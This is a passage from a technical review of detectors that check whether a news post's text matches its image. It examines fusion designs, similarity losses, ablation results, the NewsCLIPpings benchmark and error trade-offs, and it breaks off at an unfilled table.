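One of the researchers' tests fits this reading. They had a language model rewrite each text in three styles, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The text-picture scores changed even though the footage didn't, and they varied more than twice as much for fakes as for real clips. The picture-sound score, by contrast, hardly varies from clip to clip (its standard deviation is 0.02 to 0.03), so it is little help in judging whether a particular clip's pictures and sound belong together. The sound features come from a model that recognises emotion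 in speech, so the text-sound score can reflect tone but hardly the facts.

The detector's mistakes clustered at middling global scores. This is not very surprising, because the global score feeds into the verdict and has a strong negative correlation with the predicted probability that a clip is fake (−0.91 and −0.96), which Tian and colleagues acknowledge is to be expected. A middling score mostly means that the detector is unsure, and detectors tend to make more mistakes when they are unsure.

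Identifying hard clips is still useful. When the researchers passed the hardest quarter of the Chinese clips to a larger model, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 90.9%, slightly above the 89.6% the larger model achieved alone. They picked those clips by how uncertain the detector's prediction was and did not use the agreement score directly. For the English clips, they used a mix of uncertainty, confidence and agreement.

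### Illustrative pictures in honest news

The false-alarm rate of a mismatch check depends on how often honest posts carry loosely related pictures. News editors often need a picture for a story in which nothing visible happened. *NewsRECON* (2026), which retrieves news articles to establish the context of a photograph, therefore uses a language model to filter out articles whose headlines suggest that the picture is probably a stock image. The examples in the model's instructions include political decisions, stock-exchange results and interviews, which are all common news subjects.

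News articles and their pictures don't always match in a simple way, even when the subject is highly visual. In *The Connection between the Text and Images of News Articles* (2020), Oostdijk, van Halteren and colleagues analysed by hand 1,000 articles containing a keyword related to flooding. They grouped the articles into seven categories by topic and the pictures into five by what they showed. They concluded that simplistic assumptions about how text and images connect are inadequate, at least for this kind of news.

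*Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News* (2025) used models to identify frames, the aspects of an issue that a news item emphasises. The models found an average of 3.6 frames in each text but only 1.3 in each picture, so a relevant picture usually reflects just part of the story. In war coverage, texts tended to stress crime and relations with other countries, while the pictures showed military equipment and people giving speeches. A detector that checks whether the picture shows the text's main subject could flag many such articles.

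A poorly matched picture isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation either. *AI as a Tool for Fair Journalism* (2024) scored the relevance of pictures in 4,800 articles from six Maltese newspapers, partly to see whether papers used irrelevant pictures to make their stories more emotional. It found no correlation between an article's sentiment and the relevance of its picture. Some newspapers scored higher for relevance than others, so a detector with one fixed threshold would probably flag some outlets more often, regardless of how accurate their reporting was.

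None of these studies reports the share of honest items that a detector would flag as mismatched. *How does fake news use a thumbnail?* (2022) hypothesizes that fake news uses preview pictures less relevant to the headline than general news does. Even if that is true on average, the false-alarm rate depends on how much the two groups overlap. The rate may also differ on social media, where people post their own snapshots and jokes as well as links to articles.

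### Detectors in everyday use

Platforms could measure both rates on their own posts, but no public error rates seem to exist for a detector that compares text with images in daily use. Most of the public evidence concerns general-purpose assistants, which people have started using as fact-checkers. According to Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrongly dated a police video of the 2025 "Unite the Kingdom" rally to 2020. Grok and Google Lens' AI overviews also treated fake imagery of a train attack in Huntingdon, England, as real. DW, the German broadcaster, reports that Grok misidentified a current photograph from Gaza as an old one from Iraq.

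These cases include both kinds of error, but journalists picked them because they were mistakes, so they do not show how often the assistants are wrong. It is also unclear whether the assistants reached these answers by comparing text with image. Chrysidis and colleagues found that Community Notes writers often link to Grok's replies as evidence, so a wrong reply can be used to support a correction.

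Professional fact-checkers seem to rely mainly on methods other than comparing text with images. ImageWhisperer used its model to classify how fact-checkers had debunked each of 2,189 claims. Checking the source accounted for 1,268 claims, AI-detection tools for 274 and reverse image search for 131. Comparing text with images is not among the nine categories. The closest, "contextual impossibility", covers 19 claims.

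Without figures from real use, outsiders cannot tell how many true posts a detector flags for each misleading one it catches, or whether human reviewers overturn those flags. The effect on readers is also uncertain. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) points out that earlier work tested out-of-context detectors on datasets but did not establish whether their verdicts and explanations help the people who receive them.

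## How detectors compare a text with its image

Whether a detector can use a mismatch between a text and its image depends on how it combines their embeddings. Some detectors only concatenate the two embeddings. Others compute how similar they are, or check for specific names and details that conflict between the text and the image.

### Concatenation and attention

SpotFake (Singhal, Shah and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known example of the side-by-side design. It embeds the text with BERT, a pretrained language model, and the image with VGG-19, an image-recognition network, then concatenates the two embeddings and classifies the result. The researchers saw this simplicity as an advantage because earlier detectors also had to learn a side task, such as finding correlations between text and image, and their performance fell by 10% on average without it.

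A linear classifier on concatenated embeddings computes a score of the form a(image) + b(text). As the example of the two railway bridges showed, no such score can flag both swapped pairs and pass both true ones, however good the embeddings are. The classifier therefore uses both inputs without checking one against the other.

To see what would help, suppose each embedding is a single number, +1 for Murmansk and −1 for Chile:

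| Pair | Text (t) | Image (v) | Sum | Product | Distance between t and v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murmansk text, Murmansk photo | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Chile text, Chile photo | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Murmansk text, Chile photo | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Chile text, Murmansk photo | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

The swapped pairs' sums fall between those of the two matching pairs, so no single threshold can separate the swapped pairs from the matching ones. The product and the distance both separate them easily.

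A small neural network can compute that distance. One artificial neuron outputs t − v when this is positive and zero otherwise, a second does the same for v − t, and their outputs add up to the distance. SpotFake's classifier is a shallow neural network, according to *MM-Claims* (2022), so it could in principle learn to compare the text with the image. But its training doesn't require this, and the classifier may not learn the comparison if the wording already predicts most of the labels.

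Some detectors use attention to relate the text to the image. Att-RNN, the detector in *Multimodal Fusion with Recurrent Neural Networks for Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2017), processes a post word by word and uses its output at each word to weight each image feature. These weights apply to the numbers in the image embedding, so they do not link a word to a region of the picture. In *Multimodal Fusion with Co-Attention Networks for Fake News Detection*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) criticised methods that simply concatenate features and instead used attention between text and image. Att-RNN and SpotFake are now mainly of historical interest, though researchers have used them as targets for attacks.

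Attention can do more than add the separate contributions of text and image, because the text changes how much weight each part of the image gets. But it selects features without measuring whether they agree. In the usual form, the weights for each word must add up to 1, so some part of the Chilean photograph gets weight for the word "Murmansk" even if nothing in the photograph fits.

### One similarity score

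In *SAFE*, Zhou, Wu and Zafarani (2020) built what they believed was the first fake-news detector to use the similarity between text and picture. They expected mismatches in fake news because its creators may choose a dramatic picture that has little to do with the story, or may be unable to find a genuine picture of something that never happened.

SAFE uses a captioning model to describe the picture in a sentence, so that the same kind of text network can process both the article and the picture. This produces an embedding t for the text and v for the image. Their similarity is

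s = (t·v + ‖t‖‖v‖) / (2‖t‖‖v‖)

where t·v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖t‖ is the length of t. This is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Training then adds a penalty:

similarity loss = −log(s) for a true article, −log(1 − s) for a fake one

The loss for a pair with s = 0.9 is 0.11 if the article is true and 2.3 if it is fake. The full training loss is a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary classification loss.

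SAFE doesn't use s directly in its final verdict. Its classifier is linear and works on the concatenated embeddings, so it can't get all four bridge posts right either. The similarity loss only changes the embeddings that the classifier receives.

The loss still improved accuracy, from 79.6% to 87.4% on articles from PolitiFact, a US political fact-checking site, and from 81.4% to 83.8% on celebrity news from GossipCop. The PolitiFact test set had at most about 210 articles, so the gain there is 16 articles or fewer. Since the final classifier does not compare its inputs, the improvement in accuracy must come from better embeddings.

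Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that judged articles by s alone, and s does depend on the relation between the two embeddings. This version scored 73.8% on PolitiFact and 81.2% on GossipCop. About 76% of all GossipCop articles are true, so always answering "true" would score about 76% if the test set had the same mix.

Even this version may not measure agreement, because training can reduce the similarity loss without using the picture. Suppose the image network gives every picture the same embedding u, while the text network gives u to texts that sound true and −u to texts that sound fake. Then s is 1 for texts that sound true and 0 for texts that sound fake, so it appears to measure whether text and picture match but depends only on the wording.

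A similarity score that never sees the fake-news labels avoids this problem. Many later detectors take theirs from CLIP, a model that learned from a large collection of captioned images to place each picture's embedding close to that of its own caption. The score is the plain cosine similarity:

cos(t, v) = t·v / (‖t‖‖v‖)

*Similarity-Aware Multimodal Prompt Learning for Fake News Detection* (2023) uses this number to guide fusion. CAFE, a baseline in *Modality Interactive Mixture-of-Experts for Fake News Detection*, instead calculates how ambiguous the relation between text and image is and adjusts the fusion accordingly.

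A single score for a whole post is a crude summary, though. A low score doesn't show what is wrong, and changing one name in a long text may barely affect the score.

### Checking people, places and events

A more specific approach is to check whether the picture shows the people, places and events that the text names. *Improving Fake News Detection by Using an Entity-enhanced Framework* (2021) describes a detector built around these entities. In *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models*, Tahmasebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) used general models for the task instead of training a detector.

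Their system extracts the names from an article and asks a vision-language model about each one, for example whether the picture shows London Bridge. It adds up the probabilities the model gives to all variants of "yes", does the same for "no", and chooses the answer with the larger total. In a second version, the model also sees up to 20 reference pictures of the person, place or event, one at a time, and the system takes the majority answer. These pictures come from search engines and Wikidata, so this version uses outside evidence.

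A human annotator checked which of the named entities each picture really showed. The accuracies on the English-language articles were:

| Model | Persons, without → with reference pictures | Places, without → with | Events, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 66% → 73% | 81% → 78% | 76% → 72% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 61% → 78% | 79% → 73% | 71% → 77% |
| Mantis | 63% → 84% | 79% → 74% | 73% → 74% |
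| DeepSeek-VL | 66% → 80% | 79% → 62% | 70% → 72% |

Reference pictures helped every model recognise people but made them all worse at recognising places. On German articles, the pictures also helped all four models with people and events, but none with places. A picture of Hannover may show a different building from the one in the news photograph, and a search for Liverpool may return pictures of the football club.

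These accuracies are hard to interpret because visible entities are rare. The English dataset lists 2,940 person entities, of which the pictures show only 104. If the reported accuracy covers the whole list, a program that always answered "no" would score 96%. Accuracy also depended heavily on the wording of the question. InstructBLIP scored 59% on events when it was asked whether the picture showed the event, and 87% when it was asked whether the picture's content was consistent with the event. The models all had at most 13 billion parameters and are small and old by late-2026 standards, so current ones may do much better.

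Tahmasebi and colleagues also ran an easier test, in which a model only had to rank an article's original entities above altered ones. When they replaced an event with another of the same type, LLaVA chose correctly for 94% of the English articles, compared with 75% for an older system made of specialised image networks. When they replaced people at random, the older system did better, with 94% compared with LLaVA's 86%, probably because it included a network built for face recognition.

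This kind of check might catch the Chilean bridge if the model recognises the place, but it would miss the Glastonbury post, because the picture does show Glastonbury and only the year is wrong. Tahmasebi and colleagues leave checking dates to future work. A "no" from the model is also weak evidence that a post is misleading, since an honest article can name many people and places that don't appear in its one picture.

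### Separating agreement from disagreement

Several detectors from 2025 and 2026 try to find disagreements between text and image that a single global score would miss. Their designers test each part of a detector by removing it and measuring how much accuracy falls (an ablation).

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Inverse Attention Network with Intrinsic Discriminant Feature Exploitation*, argue that ordinary attention emphasises whatever is similar in text and image, which can make a mismatched post look consistent. Their detector, MIAN, therefore computes two sets of features:

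agreement weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

disagreement weights = softmax(A − agreement weights)

Q and K are learned representations of the items being compared, d is their size, A is a fixed matrix, and softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The second line gives more weight to items that received little weight in the first. A learned gate g then mixes the two sets of features in the proportions g and 1 − g.

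This calculation picks out parts of the picture that are better described as unrelated to a word than as contradicting it. Suppose a word gives four parts of the picture agreement weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If every entry of A is the same, A cancels out and the disagreement weights are about 0.15, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.28. The three parts that the word does not refer to now have the largest weights, but they may be sky and grass, which also appear in the pictures of true posts, so the rest of the network has to learn which unrelated parts matter.

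Removing the features that represent disagreement between text and image lowered MIAN's accuracy from 93.6% to 90.8% on posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, a difference of about 26 of the 942 test posts. On GossipCop, accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.8%, or about five articles. However, the main results for GossipCop list the full model at 92.3% rather than 90.1%, and this 2.2-point discrepancy is much larger than the 0.3-point drop from removing the features.

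MIAN also looks for disagreement within each modality, both among the parts of a text or picture and between the parts and the whole. On Weibo, removing the part-to-part features lowered the score by 2.3 points and removing the part-to-whole features lowered it by 2.6, almost as much as removing those that compare text with image. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mismatches between text and picture are more common in entertainment news. If they are also common in true entertainment stories, a mismatch would do little to help tell fake stories from true ones, which would fit the small effect on GossipCop.

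DMIL, the detector by Wang and colleagues, compares at three levels: words with small patches of the picture, the whole text with patches, and the whole text with the whole picture. The last comparison uses the distance D between the two CLIP embeddings:

inconsistency = 2(1 − exp(−D²/2σ²))

where σ sets how sensitive the score is. DMIL also adjusts all three signals to the topic of the post and to similar posts it retrieves, because a mismatch means different things in different kinds of news. In one of the paper's examples, the Chilean flag beside a report of a coup in Pakistan is a warning sign, while a conceptual illustration beside a report on a 25-kilometre quantum link is harmless.

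Removing all three comparisons, together with the topic adjustment applied to them, lowered performance by 1.6 points on Weibo and 1.7 on Weibo-21, a later collection from the same network. Removing the comparison of the whole text with the whole picture had the largest effect (1.3 points), and removing the comparison of words with patches had the smallest (0.8 to 0.9). These results seem to weaken the argument that one global score misses the important contradictions. So does one of the paper's case studies, in which a text about a march against Covid restrictions accompanies a picture of a crowd with EU flags. The global inconsistency score is 0.90, higher than the 0.82 for words and patches.

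The ablation may also overstate what comparison contributes. For each word, DMIL subtracts the attention weights from 1 and uses the results to add up the patch features:

local disagreement = (sum of all patch features) − (attention-weighted average)

The first term does not depend on the text. With a couple of hundred patches, it will usually be much larger than the second, so this signal contains a good deal of information about the image alone. Removing the signal therefore removes both that information and the comparison. The topic adjustment has a similar effect, since it adds a term that depends on the topic and the retrieved posts but not on the mismatch. Removing only the adjustment lowered performance by 1.5 points, almost as much as removing the entire branch.

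*IDO* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) builds two kinds of incongruity into training. It calls the first "factual", although this measure uses only the similarity between the text and image embeddings, not outside facts. IDO keeps a memory of recent fake posts and another of recent real ones, and fits a bell curve to the similarities in each. For a new post, it calculates how well the similarity fits each curve and takes the difference. This is more flexible than assuming that low similarity means fake, because the labelled posts determine where each curve lies. But a false post whose image matches its text will still look real if most real posts match too.

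The second kind, "modality incongruity", is the difference between an output computed from the image and one computed from the text. During training, a contrastive loss pushes the embeddings of a post's text and image apart when this difference is large and pulls them together when it is small. To show the idea was promising, the researchers first trained separate text and image classifiers and found that their predictions differed more on fake posts than on real ones.

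Such a gap differs from a mismatch in meaning. With two separate classifiers, an out-of-context pair could easily produce no gap, because the true text and the genuine photograph both look real. IDO may do better, because it relates words to image patches before computing the two outputs.

The ablations for all three detectors compare as follows:

| Detector and removed part | Dataset | Full model | Without the part | Difference in points |
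|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIAN, text-image disagreement | Weibo | 93.6% | 90.8% | 2.8 |
| | GossipCop | 90.1% | 89.8% | 0.3 |
| DMIL, all three comparisons | Weibo | 95.1% | 93.5% | 1.6 |
| | Weibo-21 | 95.4% | 93.7% | 1.7 |
| IDO, similarity term | Weibo | 94.7% | 94.1% | 0.6 |
| | GossipCop | 91.2% | 90.7% | 0.5 |
| | Weibo-21 | 96.3% | 95.2% | 1.1 |
| IDO, gap between outputs | Weibo | 94.7% | 93.1% | 1.6 |
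| | GossipCop | 91.2% | 89.5% | 1.7 |
| | Weibo-21 | 96.3% | 95.0% | 1.3 |

All the differences are in the same direction, but most are below two points. In IDO, whose results are averages over three runs, the similarity term matters less on every dataset than the gap between outputs. A version with neither incongruity module scored 4.1 to 5.5 points below the full model. This drop is larger than the drops from removing each module alone added together, so each module probably makes up for some of the other's absence.

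Small differences don't prove that comparison is unimportant, since these datasets may contain few posts that require it. Other parts of each detector also still combine text and image after the removal. A more direct test would change only how the same texts and pictures are paired, as in the four bridge posts.

### Training fakes to mismatch

Some detectors assume from the outset that a false post's text and image will not match. *Improving Rumor Detection by Image Captioning and Multi-Cell Bi-RNN With Self-Attention* defines a rumour as a post whose picture and text do not match, which makes the link between falsehood and mismatch true by definition. Singhal (2021), in *Inter modality Discordance for Multimodal Fake News Detection*, hypothesised that fabricating either the text or the image makes the two disagree. Singhal had earlier led the work on SpotFake, which did not compare the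 two.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Misinformation Detection in Social Media*, use a similar assumption in a detector for both human-made and AI-generated fakes. It builds on a small vision-language model and has three specialised components, or experts, for real, human-made and AI-generated content. The researchers found that trained models still confused real news with sophisticated human-made fakes. They reasoned that people who make such fakes often take pictures from unrelated sources, so text and image should match less well than in real posts. They therefore added this loss:

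(cos(t, v) − 1)² for posts assigned to the "real" expert

(cos(t, v) + 1)² for posts assigned to the "human-made" expert

Training pushes the similarity towards 1 for the first group and −1 for the second. Adding the loss raised accuracy on the researchers' own dataset from 79.7% to 82.5%, a larger gain than most in the table above.

The target of −1 is extreme because unrelated embeddings have a cosine similarity near 0. Even a fake with an entirely unrelated picture therefore starts with a loss of about 1, which reaches 0 only when training makes its embeddings point in opposite directions. The target misdescribes the Glastonbury post, whose text and picture agree. It would also misdescribe the false claim about dead voters if someone added a fitting photograph of a polling station. Li and colleagues include such posts in the category, which they define to cover authentic pictures with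 false claims as well as those with out-of-context text. The opposite problem arises for an accurate report with a loosely related stock photograph, because the loss penalizes anything less than perfect similarity.

The detector can still label such posts correctly, but only by using something other than agreement. It can do so because it computes t and v after an encoder has already mixed text and image. If the wording reveals that a post is fake, the network can make the two embeddings dissimilar however well the picture fits. Low similarity then becomes another way of encoding the label "fake", as with SAFE's loss, so the gain of 2.8 points does not prove that human-made fakes really mismatch their pictures.

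The detector is most likely to fail on new posts whose wording no longer indicates whether they are true. Its accuracy was 52% on 100 current news items that the researchers collected. Two competing detectors did slightly worse, at 48% and 47%, so the similarity loss is not the only possible cause. Isolating the effect of the loss would require training the detector with and without it, then testing both versions on false posts with matching pictures and true posts with loosely related ones.

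## Accuracy with one input and with both

Researchers commonly assume that a detector with both text and images outperforms a detector with only one. *Fact or Fake?* (2026) says the same of fusion models, although it calls them "fundamentally correlation-driven". The size of the advantage depends heavily on how researchers measure it, and only part of the advantage can come from comparing the text with the image.

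### Retraining and deletion

A controlled comparison keeps the posts, the encoders and the type of classifier the same and changes only the inputs. In a retraining test, researchers train one detector on text or images alone and another on both. In a deletion test, they train one detector on both inputs, then blank out the text or the image of each test post and measure how much the detector's accuracy falls.

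Retraining a detector without one of its inputs measures how much that input adds, whereas deleting the input from a trained detector measures how much that detector relies on it, which can be far more. Suppose the text and the image of every misleading post contain the same clue, each adds 1 to the post's score, and true posts score 0. A detector that flags every post scoring above 1.2 makes no mistakes. Without the images, every misleading post scores only 1 and the detector misses them all, so the images look essential. But a text-only detector trained from scratch would learn a threshold below 1 and make no mistakes either. Deletion can also make images look worthless if the detector ignores ones that a better detector would use.

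*NepOOC-M* reports both kinds of test on the same 228 posts. A text-only model had a macro-F1 of 94.65%, and adding an image encoder to the same text encoder gave 94.56%. Giving the two-input model black pictures, or pictures from other posts, changed at most one of its predictions. The length and closing punctuation of the captions were enough to predict most of the answers, so the model had little to gain from learning to use the pictures. The pictures could still have helped in principle, since each one appears with both a true and a misleading caption.

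### How much detectors rely on the image

Sharma and Patil ran the largest study of this question. They combined five image encoders, five text encoders, three levels of fusion and three classifiers, and trained each of the 225 combinations on three datasets. The datasets were MMFakeBench, with 11,000 text-image pairs from mixed sources; MiRAGeNews, with 14,159 usable pairs for spotting AI-generated news; and VLDBench, with 31,339 articles with images. Only the classifiers learned from the data, not the encoders. Sharma and Patil then tested the 675 resulting detectors again with the text deleted, with the image deleted, and on each of the two datasets that the detector had not trained on, for 3,375 experiments in total.

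The main measure is macro-precision, the average of the precision for "misleading" verdicts and for "true" verdicts. Deleting the image lowered it by 13.4 points on average, and deleting the text lowered it by 4.8. Sharma and Patil also used SHAP, a method that divides a detector's output among the numbers it received, to estimate how much of each verdict came from the image.

| Dataset | Points lost without the image | Points lost without the text | Image's share according to SHAP |
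|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 9.6 | 6.6 | 53.8% |
| MiRAGeNews | 21.7 | 6.5 | 67.1% |
| VLDBench | 9.0 | 1.4 | 63.8% |

These detectors clearly rely more on images than on text, but all the losses come from deleting an input, so they don't establish that images contribute 13 points. Such losses can be misleading, as the MiRAGeNews results show. With logistic regression and the images deleted, mid fusion had a macro-precision of 78.8% and late fusion only 47.9%, yet both had an AUROC of 87.3%. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen misleading post a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, so 50% is guessing. It does not depend on any threshold. The two detectors were therefore equally good at ranking posts by their text, and late fusion had much lower precision because its threshold no longer suited the scores.

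The datasets and settings also favour the image. Generated pictures often have recognisable traces, so a detector can do well on MiRAGeNews without reading the caption. Sharma and Patil cut every text to a maximum length of 64, presumably tokens, which is around 50 words. A caption usually fits, but most of VLDBench's articles would lose everything after their opening sentences. This may partly explain why deleting the text reduced accuracy so little there.

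SHAP doesn't settle the matter, since it describes the same trained detectors. It also divides the effect of any interaction among the features involved, so if a detector compared text with image, SHAP would assign some credit to each.

### Adding evidence or comparing it

The deletion results also give an estimate of what retraining would show. If the final classifier in mid or late fusion is logistic regression, it adds the outputs of the text and image classifiers with fixed weights. Deleting the image then makes the image's contribution the same for every post, so the detector ranks posts exactly as the text classifier alone would, and its AUROC equals that of a detector trained only on text. As expected, the AUROC after deletion is identical for mid and late fusion on all three datasets.

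The figures for mid fusion with logistic regression, averaged over all pairs of encoders, are:

| Dataset | Text alone | Image alone | Both | Gain over the better input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 77.7% | 78.0% | 84.9% | 6.9 points |
| MiRAGeNews | 87.3% | 93.5% | 97.0% | 3.5 points |
| VLDBench | 64.5% | 68.3% | 70.2% | 1.9 points |

Using both inputs raises AUROC by about 2 to 7 points. The gain comes from complementary evidence, because some misleading posts have suspicious wording and others have suspicious pictures. The detector only adds two separate scores, so none of the gain can come from comparing the text with the image, as the four bridge posts showed. The gain is largest on MMFakeBench, the dataset with the most varied sources.

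It is harder to tell how much comparing text with images could add. XGBoost with early fusion receives both embeddings and can respond to combinations of text and image. Its AUROC was higher than the additive detector's by 1.3 points on MMFakeBench and 1.1 points on VLDBench, but 0.9 points lower on MiRAGeNews. Some of the improvement probably comes from XGBoost using each input separately in a more flexible way. Over all datasets and fusion levels, logistic regression and XGBoost were tied on macro-precision, at 76.4% and 76.3%, and also on accuracy.

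The text encoder results support the same conclusion. DistilBERT, which was trained on text alone, had the highest average, though its lead over most of the others was tiny. It beat the text encoders from CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained to place captions close to their pictures and so should make comparison easier. The choice of image encoder mattered much more, with a gap of 7.5 points between the best and the worst on an average dataset.

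Sharma and Patil recommend early fusion, which had a macro-precision of 76.0%, compared with 74.2% for mid fusion and 74.1% for late fusion. Most of this lead comes from random forest, the weakest of the three classifiers, so it may not reflect a general benefit of giving the classifier both embeddings together. Compared with mid fusion, early fusion raised random forest's average by 5.8 points and XGBoost's by 0.9, but lowered logistic regression's by 1.4.

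This shows that detectors can get these results without comparing text with images. It is weak evidence against comparing them, because none of the detectors was given a similarity score. XGBoost would have had to learn one from the two embeddings, which is very hard because its decision trees split on one number at a time and each embedding has hundreds.

### Moving to another dataset

Early fusion's macro-precision fell from 76.0% to 56.2% when Sharma and Patil tested detectors on datasets not used in training. The results below are averages over all fusion levels. The fourth column gives scores for detectors trained and tested on the same dataset.

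| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-precision | Trained and tested on the same data | Points lost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | MiRAGeNews | 63.3% | 88.3% | 25.1 | 67.7% |
| MMFakeBench | VLDBench | 54.5% | 62.8% | 8.3 | 56.6% |
| MiRAGeNews | MMFakeBench | 62.6% | 73.2% | 10.6 | 69.3% |
| MiRAGeNews | VLDBench | 49.3% | 62.8% | 13.6 | 48.9% |
| VLDBench | MMFakeBench | 52.6% | 73.2% | 20.5 | 54.7% |
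| VLDBench | MiRAGeNews | 52.0% | 88.3% | 36.3 | 53.1% |

The smallest loss, 8.3 points, is little evidence of robustness because the detectors for VLDBench had little accuracy to lose. A new threshold would not fix the transferred detectors' poor performance, since AUROC does not depend on the threshold and four of the six AUROC figures are below 57%.

Part of the loss comes from a change of task. A detector that learned from MiRAGeNews to recognise generated pictures has no obvious way to identify disinformation in an article with an ordinary photograph. The study also has no transfer results for text-only or image-only detectors, so it shows that detectors with both inputs are fragile when the benchmark changes, but not whether they are more or less fragile than detectors with one input.

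### Finding claims worth checking

*HintsOfTruth* (van der Meer, Korshunov and colleagues, 2025) did test both kinds of detector under a shift, but for a different task. Its models decide whether a post is worth fact-checking, which depends on whether it makes a verifiable claim and whether that claim is potentially harmful, urgent and current. True and false posts can both qualify, so a model can do this task well and still be bad at judging whether a post is true.

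The researchers fine-tuned each model separately, so this is a retraining test. They trained the models on CheckThat, a set of 3,175 tweets, and tested them on other tweets from that set and on the real posts in their own dataset, HintsOfTruth.

| Model | Input | Accuracy on CheckThat | Accuracy on HintsOfTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | Text | 72.4% | 77.5% |
| BERT-base | Text | 74.8% | 68.5% |
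| ViT-large | Image | 68.6% | 56.1% |
| BLIP | Both | 80.1% | 67.1% |
| BLIP2 | Both | 79.7% | 73.0% |

On CheckThat, the best model with both inputs was 5.3 points ahead of the best text-only model. On the new dataset, the best text-only model was 4.5 points ahead, even though TinyBERT, which takes only text, has 14 million parameters and BLIP2, which takes both inputs, has 1.17 billion. The researchers conclude that well-configured text encoders perform about as well as models with both inputs.

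Text did so well because many of the posts that were not worth checking came from collections of plain picture descriptions, such as "a man in a black hat and blue shirt taking a picture". These don't sound like claims, and the researchers acknowledge that the text encoders mainly picked up on this difference. TinyBERT's lead may also depend on its threshold, as the larger BERT models did much worse.

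One group of posts did involve mismatches, as it consisted of Reddit posts whose pictures someone had swapped. The researchers labelled them all as not worth checking because the text and picture had no connection. BLIP and BLIP2 got only 42% and 54% of these right. BERT-large got 83% from the text alone, so success on this group doesn't require comparison. The label also reverses the usual one, since a dataset of out-of-context pairs would treat the same mismatch as a sign of deception.

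A much larger vision-language model, Pixtral, reached 91.8% on HintsOfTruth with instructions and no fine-tuning. The researchers did not test it without the pictures, so its lead over TinyBERT could come from the pictures, its size or its better understanding of text.

### Pairs that require comparison

Measuring what comparison contributes requires a dataset in which each input is nearly useless alone. Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021), in *NewsCLIPpings*, set out to build one after finding a weakness in an earlier dataset, where false articles were made by replacing names. On one task from that dataset, a model given only the names reached 90% accuracy, close to the 93% the original system reached with text and images. On another task, it reached 96%, compared with the original system's 76%.

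Luo and colleagues therefore took captioned photographs from The Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington Post, and used each caption twice, once with its own photograph and once with another. A text-only detector labels both copies of a caption the same way, so its accuracy is always 50%.

A program chose the wrong photographs in four ways. It looked for:

- the photograph that best matched the caption according to CLIP;
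- a photograph whose own caption was similar but named different people and places;
- a photograph of the same person in a different context;
- a photograph of a similar scene at a different event.

The researchers then filtered the pairs until CLIP rated the wrong photograph at least as good a match as the right one in half the cases. They did not balance most of the photographs as they had the captions, but an image-only model reached only 52.9% accuracy on the main test set of 7,264 pairs.

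A fine-tuned CLIP model given both inputs reached 60.2% accuracy, or 66.1% after training on all the available data. These scores are 7 to 13 points above the image-only score. Since the text alone is useless here and the image nearly so, almost all of that gain must come from comparing the two.

Later detectors did better. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Multimodal Out-of-Context Detection with Soft Logic Regularization*, raised a CLIP model's accuracy from 67.3% to 70.5% by checking the caption phrase by phrase. Their training encourages the model to treat a caption as matching only if every phrase does, and it multiplies the phrases' probabilities together. This strict rule could easily cause false alarms, because a caption with ten phrases, each with a 95% chance of matching, has only a 60% chance of matching as a whole.

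Better encoders seem to have made more difference than better rules. Papadopoulos and colleagues reached 80.7% with a similarity score from a larger version of CLIP than the one Luo and colleagues had used to filter the pairs. RED-DOT, a much more elaborate detector, reached only 81.7% without outside evidence.

AITR, a detector by Papadopoulos and colleagues that also compares each post with pictures and text from the web, appears to have the highest reported score on this benchmark, at 93.3%. In *SAFE-MR*, Ni (2026) re-ran several systems on a different selection of 5,000 NewsCLIPpings pairs. AITR reached 88.2%, a newer system called TRUST-VL 90.1% and Ni's own detector 91.5%, while a simple fusion of CLIP embeddings reached 80.2%. Web evidence probably accounts for much of the gap of about ten points between the simple fusion and the leading systems. When Ni removed that evidence for 600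 posts from three benchmarks, the accuracy of four systems fell from 77–85% to 60–64%. Because this was a deletion test, it may exaggerate how much the evidence adds.

### Misses and false alarms

NewsCLIPpings also offers a way to test the claim that comparison reduces both kinds of error. A text-only detector that flags 30% of the captions wrongly flags 30% of the true pairs and misses 70% of the mismatched ones. Wherever it sets its threshold, its two error rates add up to 100%. Luo and colleagues report separate accuracies for true and mismatched pairs, which give these error rates:

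| | True pairs flagged | Mismatched pairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only detector that flags 30% of captions | 30% | 70% |
| VisualBERT, pretrained on news | 22% | 61% |
| CLIP | 30% | 50% |
| CLIP, trained on all available data | 24% | 44% |
| CLIP with a different, larger image encoder | 32% | 36% |
| People | 4% | 65% |

Every detector that used both inputs missed fewer mismatched pairs than a text-only detector with the same rate of false alarms. CLIP, for example, missed 50% of them, compared with 70% for the text-only detector. More training data then reduced both of CLIP's error rates. The larger encoder cut misses by 14 points but slightly increased false alarms. A text-only detector can still raise fewer false alarms than any of these models by flagging only 10% of captions, but it then misses 90% of the mismatched pairs.

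The human figures come from a test in which five crowd workers judged each of 200 pairs without a search engine. Their average accuracy was 65.6%, and CLIP reached 66.5% on the same pairs. The workers accepted almost any plausible photograph, so they hardly ever rejected a true pair but missed most of the mismatched ones, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show.

Zhang, Trinh and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Detection of Out-of-Context Misinformation with Neural-Symbolic-Enhanced Large Multimodal Model*, list two error rates for about a dozen detectors on this benchmark. They call them FAR and FRR but don't define them, so it is unclear which one counts false alarms. The trade-off is visible either way:

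| Detector | Accuracy | FAR | FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
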